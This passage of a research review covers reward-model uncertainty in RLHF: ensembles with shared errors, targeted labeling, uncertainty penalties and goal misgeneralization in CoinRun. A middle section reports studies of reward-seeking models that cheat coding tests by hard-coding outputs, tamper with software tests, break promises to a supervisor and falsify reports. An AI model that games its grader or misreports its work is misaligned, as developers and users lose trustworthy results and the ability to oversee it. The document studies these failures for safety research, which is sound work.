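- About half of an assistant's responses turned into lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the post.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers.

Policies trained on the individual members mostly developed the same habits. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They suspect that dropout and epistemic neural networks, which have built-in random priors, have the same weakness.

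The model used to evaluate a policy can also share the ensemble's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues scored their policies with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble, and with PaLM 2, which was not trained on them. The PaLM 2 scores showed more overoptimization.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reported a similar result after training a policy on grade-school math with several language models as evaluators. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but late in training it kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell.

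### Accurate reward models, failing policies

Shared errors often come from the comparisons themselves. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. A formula supplied the preferences. They trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

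| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the failing policies above the successful ones, so the fault lay in the rewards, not in policy training. In the reaching task, faster arm movement correlated with slightly higher reward in the training data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, and the reward model learned to give higher reward the further back the spoon moved, even past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

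Tien and colleagues also tested distractor features, inputs that don't affect the true reward. For the reaching robot, these included its joint angles and speeds. The policy improved as they removed more of these features. Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs.

Members of an ensemble usually train on the same comparisons, so their data contains the same coincidences. Different random seeds can still lead them to learn different rewards. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes a simulated agent that carries a glass of water to a goal. The water becomes still when the agent stops, and on direct routes the agent stops at the goal, so a reward for still water fits the data. Some training runs learned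 this reward and others learned the real one, which should make the task a good case for targeting uncertainty.

Choosing comparisons by information gain or volume removal did not reliably help. Across six tasks, the results were often statistically indistinguishable from those of the standard method. On the simplest task, the average return was 7.3 with information gain and 12.9 with the standard method, while on a task with lava it was 13.3 with information gain and 8.7 with the standard method. Chen and colleagues' proposed method scored 18.1 and 17.7 on these two tasks. It selects an episode by information gain and then places it in a complete ranking, which implies many further comparisons. Each task was run with five seeds, so the evidence for the method's advantage is modest.

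### Members from different model families

Building an ensemble from different companies' models should vary its errors more than changing a seed does. Most of the recent measurements come from panels of AI judges, not from reward models trained on the same comparisons. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much information as this number of independent judges:

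n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had 2.2 effective votes between them. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so using different families removed only part of the overlap.

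More accurate judges can share more errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between the errors of frontier models and those of much weaker open-weight models was only 0.07.

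That low correlation is less useful for targeting than it looks. Suppose a strong judge is right on 92% of pairs and a weak one on 66%, close to the averages in the study, and their errors have a correlation of 0.07. They would disagree on about 35% of pairs. Having people label those pairs would find about 55% of the strong judge's errors, but the strong judge would be wrong on only one in eight of the labeled pairs. Two judges as accurate as the strong one, with an error correlation of 0.56, would disagree on about 6% of pairs. Labeling those would find only 40% of either judge's errors, though each judge would be wrong on half of the labeled pairs.

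Some errors remain no matter which model families an ensemble combines. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured how often four models from different families agreed on the same wrong answer. They never did so on two sets of competition math problems, but they did on 3.0% of graduate science questions and 14.3% of questions in a broad multiple-choice test.

An ensemble of models from different families can reveal errors that come from one model's pretraining, but it may miss errors that come from the labeled data. If five models from five companies all train on pairs in which the better summary is longer, all five may learn to reward length.

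### Training members to disagree

A more direct remedy is to make the members find different explanations for the same labels. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, do this with several heads on a shared backbone, using unlabeled examples from the situations where the model will be used. Their method, DivDis, minimizes this loss:

loss = error on labeled data + λ₁ × M + λ₂ × R

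M is the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the unlabeled examples. It is zero when one head's prediction does not help predict another's. Rewarding opposite answers would not work, because a head could reverse another's answers while relying on the same feature. R keeps each head from giving the same answer to almost every example. After training, people label a few of the examples on which the heads differ most, and the method keeps the head that gets the most of these right.

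In one test on photographs of birds, every labeled waterbird appeared over water and every labeled land bird over land, so a model could fit the training labels perfectly by classifying only the backgrounds. The unlabeled photographs included the other combinations. On the worst-performing combination of bird and background, DivDis with two heads was 82.4% accurate, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two. Using labels to pick the better member of the ordinary ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, which suggests that neither member had learned to recognize the birds well.

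DivDis could also pick its head with randomly chosen labels. Random selection took more labels than targeting, but the final accuracy was the same once both had picked the same head. In these experiments, forced diversity, not targeting, changed what the model could learn.

For the summarizer, this approach could produce one head that rewards accuracy and another that rewards length, if the unlabeled pool includes pairs where the two conflict. It addresses shared errors that arise because several rules fit the same labels, but not mistakes in the labels themselves, which every head learns to reproduce. With only a few heads, it might also produce some that reward irrelevant features, such as length and formatting, and none that rewards accuracy. Lee and colleagues tested it on image and text classification, not reward models, and the results varied. On a dataset of celebrity faces, DivDis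 reached 55.0% accuracy on the worst group, while earlier methods reached up to 81.1% when tuned with labels identifying the groups.

### Distance as a separate signal

A rule based on distance from the training data, such as the last-layer Laplace formula, could select the padded summary if its length or style is unusual. Eisenstein and colleagues recommended that future work represent this kind of shift explicitly, but did not test a method for doing so.

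Measurements by Tien and colleagues suggest that distance from the reward model's training data can help detect some shared failures. They trained a classifier to distinguish that data from the policy's behavior, and used it to estimate the KL divergence between the two. In one version of the feeding task, hiding the food from the reward model cut the policy's success rate from 97.3% to 4.0% and raised the estimated divergence from 4.7 to 45.7. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

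When Tien and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward for the same estimated divergence during policy training, performance got worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit errors in the classifier as well. They had trained the classifier beforehand and did not update it. This is evidence against using a fixed distance estimate as a training reward, but it doesn't show whether distance is useful for choosing queries, where a person's answer can correct a false alarm.

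Choosing queries far from the training data can expose errors that all members make when they extrapolate. It misses errors in regions the data covers well, such as a preference for confident falsehoods learned from labelers who favored them throughout the training data.

### Random and expert-chosen queries

Random queries don't depend on the ensemble's uncertainty, so they can reveal shared errors that disagreement misses, though they seldom reveal rare ones. They are more likely to do so if developers sample from the current policy, because a policy that exploits an error makes it common in the samples.

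Finding examples of an error may not be enough to fix it. Tien and colleagues repeatedly sampled ten episodes from the latest policy, labeled every comparison between pairs of these episodes and between them and the original episodes, and then updated the reward model and policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model still had very low test error and still appeared to misidentify the reward.

Randomly sampled labels also allow developers to measure the shared error, although noise in the ratings can distort the result. If a person rates a response too low, every member appears to have rated it too high. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise adds its whole variance to the estimated shared error and does not affect disagreement. They propose collecting two ratings with unrelated errors, calculating the ensemble's error against each, and taking the covariance of the two results. In simulations,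 this came within 0.002 of the true value at every noise level. Two AI raters may not be good enough for this, because the two that Afrin and Shihab compared had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find errors that judges share. They used 100 human labels per dataset to choose among four ways of combining or filtering the judges' votes. This procedure selected a plain majority vote on all eight factuality datasets they tried, so the labels served as a check but did not lead to a better way of voting.

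Experts can look for rare errors deliberately. Someone who suspects that the reward models favor length can pair short accurate summaries with long inaccurate ones, a combination that might rarely appear in a random sample. This works only for errors that somebody suspects, so random queries remain useful for the rest. Both approaches need labelers who can recognize the error, because otherwise their answers will reinforce it.

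A few shared errors need a different input or model, not different labels. In the itch-scratching task, Tien and colleagues tried more comparisons, larger reward models, error-free preferences and the removal of distractors, but the policy still failed. The reward model had the position and force information it needed to detect a scratch, but did not learn to combine it. The policy performed much better when they added an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch.

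## Whether a corrected reward changes what the policy pursues

Correcting a reward model can change what a policy pursues only if it changes the rewards the policy receives during training. If two goals lead to the same rewards in every training situation, the policy can learn either one, and more accurate rewards for other situations do not affect which it learns.

### The coin at the end of the level

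The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to run from the left side of a level, past enemies and obstacles, to a coin. Only the coin earned points, and it was worth 10. In every training level the coin was at the right end, next to a wall. In the test levels it could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

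The reward was correct throughout. In every training level, going to the end earned the same 10 points as collecting the coin, so the rewards did not favor the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn an unintended goal when it is simpler than the intended one or gives more frequent signs of progress.

Counting collected coins understates the failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent probably collected most of its coins only because they were on its way.

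Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether a failing policy is pursuing a goal. They compare how likely its movements would be if it were seeking some reward with how likely they would be under arbitrary rules. On a small grid, a policy that walked to the goal's old location was 99.99% likely to be goal-directed, compared with 7% for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation is impractical in large environments.

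### What a label on a misplaced coin changes

Suppose developers had instead trained a reward model for CoinRun on comparisons from the training levels, and it had learned to reward reaching the end. In a targeted query, they could show a person a level with the coin in the middle and ask whether the person prefers an agent that collects the coin or one that runs past it. After a few answers, the reward model might correctly score behavior on levels where the coin isn't at the end.

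But if the policy trains on the same levels as before, training never uses those new scores. When the old and new reward models agree on everything the policy does in training, the same random seed produces the same policy. In practice, retraining the reward model would shift its other scores a little, but there is no particular reason these shifts would make the policy pursue the coin.

Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent could misgeneralize its goal even if its critic, the part that estimates future reward, had learned the true values. The critic guides the training of the actor, which chooses the agent's moves, but the two can learn different things. In the CoinRun agent, the critic gave high values near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible, and valued the position just before the wall most. Yet when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it did so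 all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that a wrong reward and a wrongly learned goal can also occur together. A corrected reward model can help developers tell which fault remains. If it gives the policy's unwanted behavior in a new situation a low score, the policy has learned the wrong goal, but if it gives a high score, the reward model still needs correction. Tien and colleagues, for example, found that their learned rewards scored failing robot policies above successful ones.

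### Practicing on the queried situations

Changing the training levels fixed the CoinRun agent. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably in the test, and randomizing the coin in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level and found that the agent could then handle coins placed anywhere.

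This is the best argument that targeting can affect a policy's goals. A search for informative queries looks for situations where plausible rewards disagree, and in these situations a policy's possible goals would often lead it to act differently. Developers can train the policy on these situations as well as label them, and they can label far fewer than the policy practices on. If 2 percent of 100,000 levels have misplaced coins, the policy practices on 2,000 such levels, but people would need to label only enough of them for the reward model to score the rest correctly.

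How much variety training needs depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, then repeated the training with the cheese placed anywhere in increasingly large regions around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

The added situations must also be ones where the intended goal and the goal the policy has learned lead to different behavior. In another game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Adding keys exposed this habit, which rearranging the chests would not have done.

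For a language model, the effect of a correction depends on whether the query concerns a new response or a new prompt. If people compare a short accurate summary of a familiar post with a long inaccurate one, the correction can affect the policy as soon as it generates short summaries in training. If the query is about a two-line post and the training prompts contain only long posts, developers also have to add two-line posts to the prompts.

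The coin experiments used the game's own reward, so they involved no human labels. The query-selection studies described earlier did not separate the effect of a corrected reward from that of practicing on the queried situations. Asghari and colleagues, for example, trained their policy on the same prompts they drew queries from and did not search for new kinds of prompt. A direct test could start with a CoinRun reward model that wrongly rewards reaching the end of the level. Researchers would correct it with labels on misplaced coins, then train one group of policies on the original levels and another on levels that include misplaced coins. If the argument is right, only the second group will learn to seek the coin.

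### Using the reward model to choose actions

A corrected reward model can change behavior without any policy training if the system uses it to choose actions. For example, an agent that plans its route through a CoinRun level by predicting the reward of each option will head for a misplaced coin as soon as the reward model assigns high reward to reaching it.

ReQueST's agent planned with the learned reward, so the labels directly affected its actions. Its success in the map task is the clearest example of targeted queries changing an agent's behavior in a new situation, though the task relied on a hand-written movement model.

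Language models can do something similar with best-of-n sampling, but the reward model can choose only among the responses the policy writes. If the policy pads 90% of its summaries of two-line posts, 16 samples will include at least one unpadded summary 81% of the time. If it pads 99% of them, that falls to 15%.

Planning also makes any remaining reward error more dangerous. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans with a biased reward model, better predictions of its actions' effects can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

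### Policies that aim to please the grader

Adding misplaced coins rules out the goal of reaching the end, but not every unintended goal. The policy could still aim to do whatever the grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores the policy's behavior in training, such as a reward model or a set of software tests.

| Goal the policy might learn | Reward when the coin is at the end | Reward when the coin is elsewhere |
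|---|---|---|
| Reach the end of the level | 10 | 10 only if the coin is on the way |
| Collect the coin | 10 | 10 |
| Do whatever the grader rewards | 10 | 10 |

The CoinRun agent presumably had no concept of a grader, but a large language model can have one. Researchers call a model reward-seeking when it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a coding task by writing the expected test results into its program. If the model refrains only because it thinks the grader would catch the cheating, it is seeking reward without reward hacking.

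Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured this tendency in language models at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They could not simply watch a model's ordinary behavior, because pleasing the grader and doing what developers want usually lead to the same actions. They therefore changed the model's beliefs:

1. They generated thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as users or the company's leadership, prefers the opposite.
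2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how much their behavior differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preference.

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In 14 coding tests involving harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly on average. When the other authorities conflicted with each other, the models' choices changed much less across versions. The size of the increase in siding with the grader varied, and the evidence was mixed on some tests.

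In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents told the model that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents, so the large gap came mainly from the model breaking fewer promises when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, on falsifying reports, also showed a much larger gap late in training.

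Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It identified the right authority in most cases, though a model trained to please users sometimes appeared to favor the grader. They also tested models that Redwood Research had trained with rewards the models could earn by tampering with software tests. On one coding choice, a version of gpt-oss-120b trained this way shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

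The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from one o3 run and mostly short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The effect may depend on the model or its training, but the documents could also have failed to change Olmo's behavior for other reasons. Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

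### Whether a better grader removes the goal

None of these experiments improved a grader and then measured whether the model became less reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues argue that more varied training may not help, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will earn as much reward as one that pursues what its developers intend. They cite earlier work in which training against misbehavior generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. A better reward model would still improve a reward-seeking policy's behavior wherever the policy expects that reward model to be applied. But the policy could still misbehave when it believes that it isn't being graded or that the grader rewards something else.

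A formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, makes the argument more precise. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), it closely tracked how a trait spread in a small simulated policy whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. A trait that was correlated with quality became more common even though it earned no reward itself, and one that was negatively correlated became rarer. In its simplest form, the equation is:

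change in the share of responses with a trait = covariance of the trait and m

Here m is the factor by which a training step multiplies a response's probability. Suppose half of a model's responses come from reasoning about the grader. If the grader has errors that this reasoning exploits, m might be 1.1 for those responses and 0.9 for the others, so their share rises from 50% to 55%. If the errors are gone and both kinds of response earn the same reward, m is 1 for both and the share stays at 50%.

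By this reasoning, correcting the reward early could prevent some reward-seeking, because it removes the advantage of thinking about the grader. Correcting it later would stop that advantage from growing but might not reverse its effects. The results on models trained to tamper with tests fit the idea that exploitable rewards encourage reward-seeking, but don't show that targeted labels would prevent it.

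More varied training could also have the opposite effect from the one in CoinRun. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. With 100 equally common environments, a policy practices a trick that works in only one of them during 1% of training, but it can practice trying to please the grader throughout. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. These are predictions about training in general, not measurements of the effect of adding queried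 situations.

Adding misplaced coins is still worthwhile because it removes a goal known to fail. A few new kinds of situation would also add little variety to a large language model's training. To test whether targeting affects reward-seeking, researchers could use the same labels to correct one model's grader early in training and another's late, then compare the two models using Højmark and colleagues' method.

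## Asking for labels or penalizing uncertain rewards

Once developers know which responses a reward model is uncertain about, they can ask people to label some of them, or lower the rewards of all of them so that the policy avoids them. A penalty takes effect immediately and needs no labels, but it leaves the reward model unchanged, whereas labels can correct it.

### Three penalties

The usual penalties replace an ensemble's average reward with one of these:

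- average − λ × standard deviation
- average − λ × variance
- the lowest reward from any member

The developer chooses λ, which sets how cautious the policy will be. Suppose five ensemble members give a response rewards of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 0. The average is 3.2, the standard deviation 1.6 and the variance 2.56. With λ at 0.5, subtracting λ times the standard deviation from the average gives 2.4, and subtracting λ times the variance gives 1.92. Taking the lowest reward gives 0, so one member's low reward can rule out a response. The variance rule can be even harsher. With λ at 2, it gives −1.92, which is lower than any member's reward.

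Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the plain average, the variance rule and the lowest-member rule from one formula:

cautious reward = −β log(average of exp(−reward / β))

A very large β gives the average reward, and a β near zero gives the lowest. In between, the result is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2β, which is exact if the uncertainty follows a bell curve. Changing both minus signs in the formula to plus signs raises uncertain rewards instead, which would push the policy toward unfamiliar responses. The same estimate can therefore be used to explore uncertain regions or to avoid them.

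### The first results with language models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules with ensembles of five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A seven-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and the gold reward. In one version, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

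The first experiments used best-of-n sampling, with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. The variance and lowest-member rules showed no overoptimization, while using the plain average led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a small weight of 0.01, which keeps the policy near its starting point, prevented overoptimization without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, and performance suffered.

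λ is still chosen by trial and error. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β in their formula to the weight on the KL penalty, though they note that the two need not match. A weight of 0.01 would make λ 50, whereas Coste and colleagues report a run with λ at 0.1.

### Variance-aware policy updates

Banerjee and colleagues leave the reward alone and vary the strength of the KL penalty. Their training objective is:

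average of [reward − variance × log(π / π₀)]

Here π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and starting policies give to a response. Making a response twice as likely adds a penalty of 0.07 if its reward has a variance of 0.1, and 2.8 if the variance is 4.

They illustrate this with three possible responses, the worst of which has the least certain reward. Across 1,000 simulated sets of reward estimates, ordinary training produced a policy worse than the starting one 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for variance-aware training.

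The main experiment used GPT-2 as the policy and an ensemble of ten reward models, with 80 policies trained by each method. The risk of ending up worse than the starting policy fell from 29% with ordinary training to 5% with the variance-aware method, but the average reward hardly changed (0.31 and 0.34, respectively).

Six further pairings used larger policies, with language models as judges. Each judge gave a range of plausible scores, and the training reward was drawn at random from that range. This made the uncertainty estimate correct by construction, which real projects can't count on. Even so, risk fell from 36% to 7% in one pairing but only from 48% to 41% in another. The method also helped less when responses had similar variances, because it then had little basis for distinguishing them.

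### An exploit stopped and a good response lost

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives 8 to a good reply and 20 to a padded one full of bold text and buzzwords. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average reward for the same prompt from each reward and divides by the spread. The padded reply gets +1.66 and the good one gets −0.15, so the policy learns to write more like the padded reply and less like the good one.

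Now suppose an ensemble's standard deviation is 8 for the padded reply and 0.5 for the good one. With λ at 2, the penalized rewards are 4 and 7, and the policy favors the good reply before anyone has labeled either. (Pan and colleagues' own method gives uncertain responses less weight in the update instead of subtracting a penalty. It reduced reward hacking in their experiments on three preference datasets.)

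The summarizer shows the opposite case. Suppose four ensemble members all give an ordinary summary a reward of 2. A one-sentence summary in an unfamiliar style is better, but the members give it 1, 2, 4 and 5. Its average is 3 and its standard deviation is 1.58, so with λ = 1 its penalized reward is 1.42. That is below the ordinary summary's 2, so the policy learns to avoid the better summary.

One label would be enough to change this. If a person prefers the unfamiliar summary to the ordinary one, the members that predicted this become more credible. Giving them more weight raises the average to 3.67 and lowers the standard deviation to 1.40, for a penalized reward of 2.27. If the person prefers the ordinary summary, the average falls to 1.75, and the policy avoids the unfamiliar style for a good reason.

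Without a label, the penalty could last indefinitely. The policy stops writing such summaries, so people who label the policy's own output never see one. Coste and colleagues measured a similar effect. With noisy labels, disagreement about the policy's responses increased by about 2.5 times during training on the average reward, but by only about 20% with the variance penalty. The penalized policy was safer, but it also produced fewer responses worth labeling.

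### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

A penalty can also be based on how unfamiliar a response is, rather than on disagreement. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network's predictions are worse on unfamiliar responses, so the method subtracts the prediction error from the reward. This requires no ensemble or human labels.

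They used the penalty to choose among a small Llama model's answers to grade-school math problems. As the number of candidates grew, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 candidates was 81.1%. The penalty moved one long, wrong answer from first place to 996th out of 1,000. Like other signals based on distance, it can catch some errors that all the models in an ensemble share.

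However, these tests provide little evidence about lost novelty, because none included a task on which the best response looks unusual. The prompts also require a particular answer format, so an answer that looks familiar is more likely to be right. On a set of harder, mostly non-mathematical problems, using the penalty alone gave the correct answer 22.1% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the reward model alone and 11.0% for both together, so using the reward model was worse than leaving it out.

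The estimate was also sensitive to the size of the predictor network. Larger networks matched the reward model's features more closely but lowered accuracy from 81–82% to 78–80%. Yu and colleagues explain that these networks had also become good at predicting the features of unfamiliar responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) more directly penalizes a response for how far its features lie from those of the fine-tuned model that policy training starts from.

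### How the two compare

| | Asking for labels | Penalizing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Human time for each query, then retraining | Extra computing for every response the policy trains on |
| Speed | Hours to weeks | Immediate |
| Good but unfamiliar responses | A label can clear them | The policy avoids them until the reward model changes |
| Uncertainty estimate too high | Wastes a label | Lowers a correct reward throughout training |
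| Uncertainty estimate too low | Misses the error | Misses the error |

The computing cost of a penalty is high with an ensemble of complete reward models and low with small heads on a shared backbone.

Penalties depend more on the uncertainty estimate than query selection does. To choose queries, developers only need to rank responses by uncertainty, but a penalty subtracts the estimate from the reward, so its size matters too. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five ensemble members, the estimated variance has a typical error of 71%. By the same formula, 100 heads would reduce the error to 14%, though neither figure includes errors that the members share. According to *RewardUQ*, most studies use a single estimator without comparing it with others.

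If the estimate is disagreement, an error that every member makes leads to neither a query nor a noticeable penalty.

However, penalties can cover aleatoric uncertainty, which more labels cannot remove. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers rewards both where the model lacks data and where people's preferences are inconsistent. This penalty cut reward-hacking incidents by 93.6% in small grid worlds. For a language model, the same rule might discourage responses merely because people disagree about them.

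### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

No published experiment appears to compare human labels on uncertain responses with a penalty on the same responses. Two studies come close.

Bukharin and colleagues compared two uses of ensemble disagreement: retraining the reward model on about 1,000 adversarial pairs per round, and subtracting the ensemble's standard deviation from the reward, with the weight λ tuned between 0.1 and 1. Retraining gave a gold reward at least as high as the penalty did in simulation, and the most stable policy training on real preference data. They suspect that the penalty adds noise, because disagreement is almost unrelated to the quality of ordinary responses. The result favors correcting the reward model over penalizing uncertain rewards, but it does not show how much human labels would help, because the method assumed the labels instead of collecting them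 from people.

The other study, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), tests whether ensembles still help when fresh labels keep arriving, a question Coste and colleagues left open. It covers four rounds of labeling and policy training. In each round, a gold reward model labeled the current policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, with no targeting by uncertainty. Pooling all the labels to train a single reward model was the most robust approach. Keeping a separate reward model from each round and using their average or lowest reward did worse than pooling with reward models of 70 million parameters, but nearly matched it with 160 million.

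Every group received fresh labels, so the study compares ways of using labels rather than comparing labels against penalties. The results suggest that, at least for small models, training one reward model on all the labels works better than cautiously combining several models that were each trained on only some of them. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds with every approach.

A third possibility is to ask an AI judge during policy training. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, sending the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs to the judge produced a policy with a win rate of 29.8% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. Sending a similar share at random gave 28.5%, and sending none gave 28.1%. The experiment did not include a policy trained with a penalty on uncertain rewards. Even an AI judge is slow compared with a penalty. On one benchmark, consulting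 the judge on 42.5% of pairs raised the scoring time from 107 seconds to 609.

### Penalizing until the labels arrive

Developers can penalize uncertain rewards while they wait for labels. They don't need a separate rule for when to remove the penalty, because retraining on the labels lowers the uncertainty, which shrinks the penalty.

It matters to protect the policy until new labels arrive, because late labels may not undo the damage from overoptimization. Wolf and colleagues found that an overoptimized policy was hard to recover by training it further in the next round, even with an updated reward model. Restarting from the original policy each round was more reliable, but it discards anything useful the policy had learned.

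The queries should not come only from the penalized policy, since it avoids the responses that most need labels. Developers could collect queries with a second policy that is never deployed, trained using the version of the formula that raises uncertain rewards. They could then label responses that might be better than what the penalized policy already writes. The unfamiliar summary qualifies because its average plus one standard deviation is 4.58, above the ordinary summary's reward of 2. A response with an average of −3 and a standard deviation of 1 reaches only −2, so it does not qualify, and the policy will avoid it with or without a penalty.

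Penalties may still help after the reward model is retrained. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) have a language model periodically read the policy's training responses and write penalties for bad behavior that the reward model seems to reward. A judge then applies these penalties to every response. The method does not rely on disagreement, so it can catch an error that a whole ensemble shares, if the language model recognizes the behavior as bad. In clinical counseling and creative writing, it allowed longer training and gave better results on outside benchmarks than the reward model alone. The gains held after Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the behaviors the method had found.
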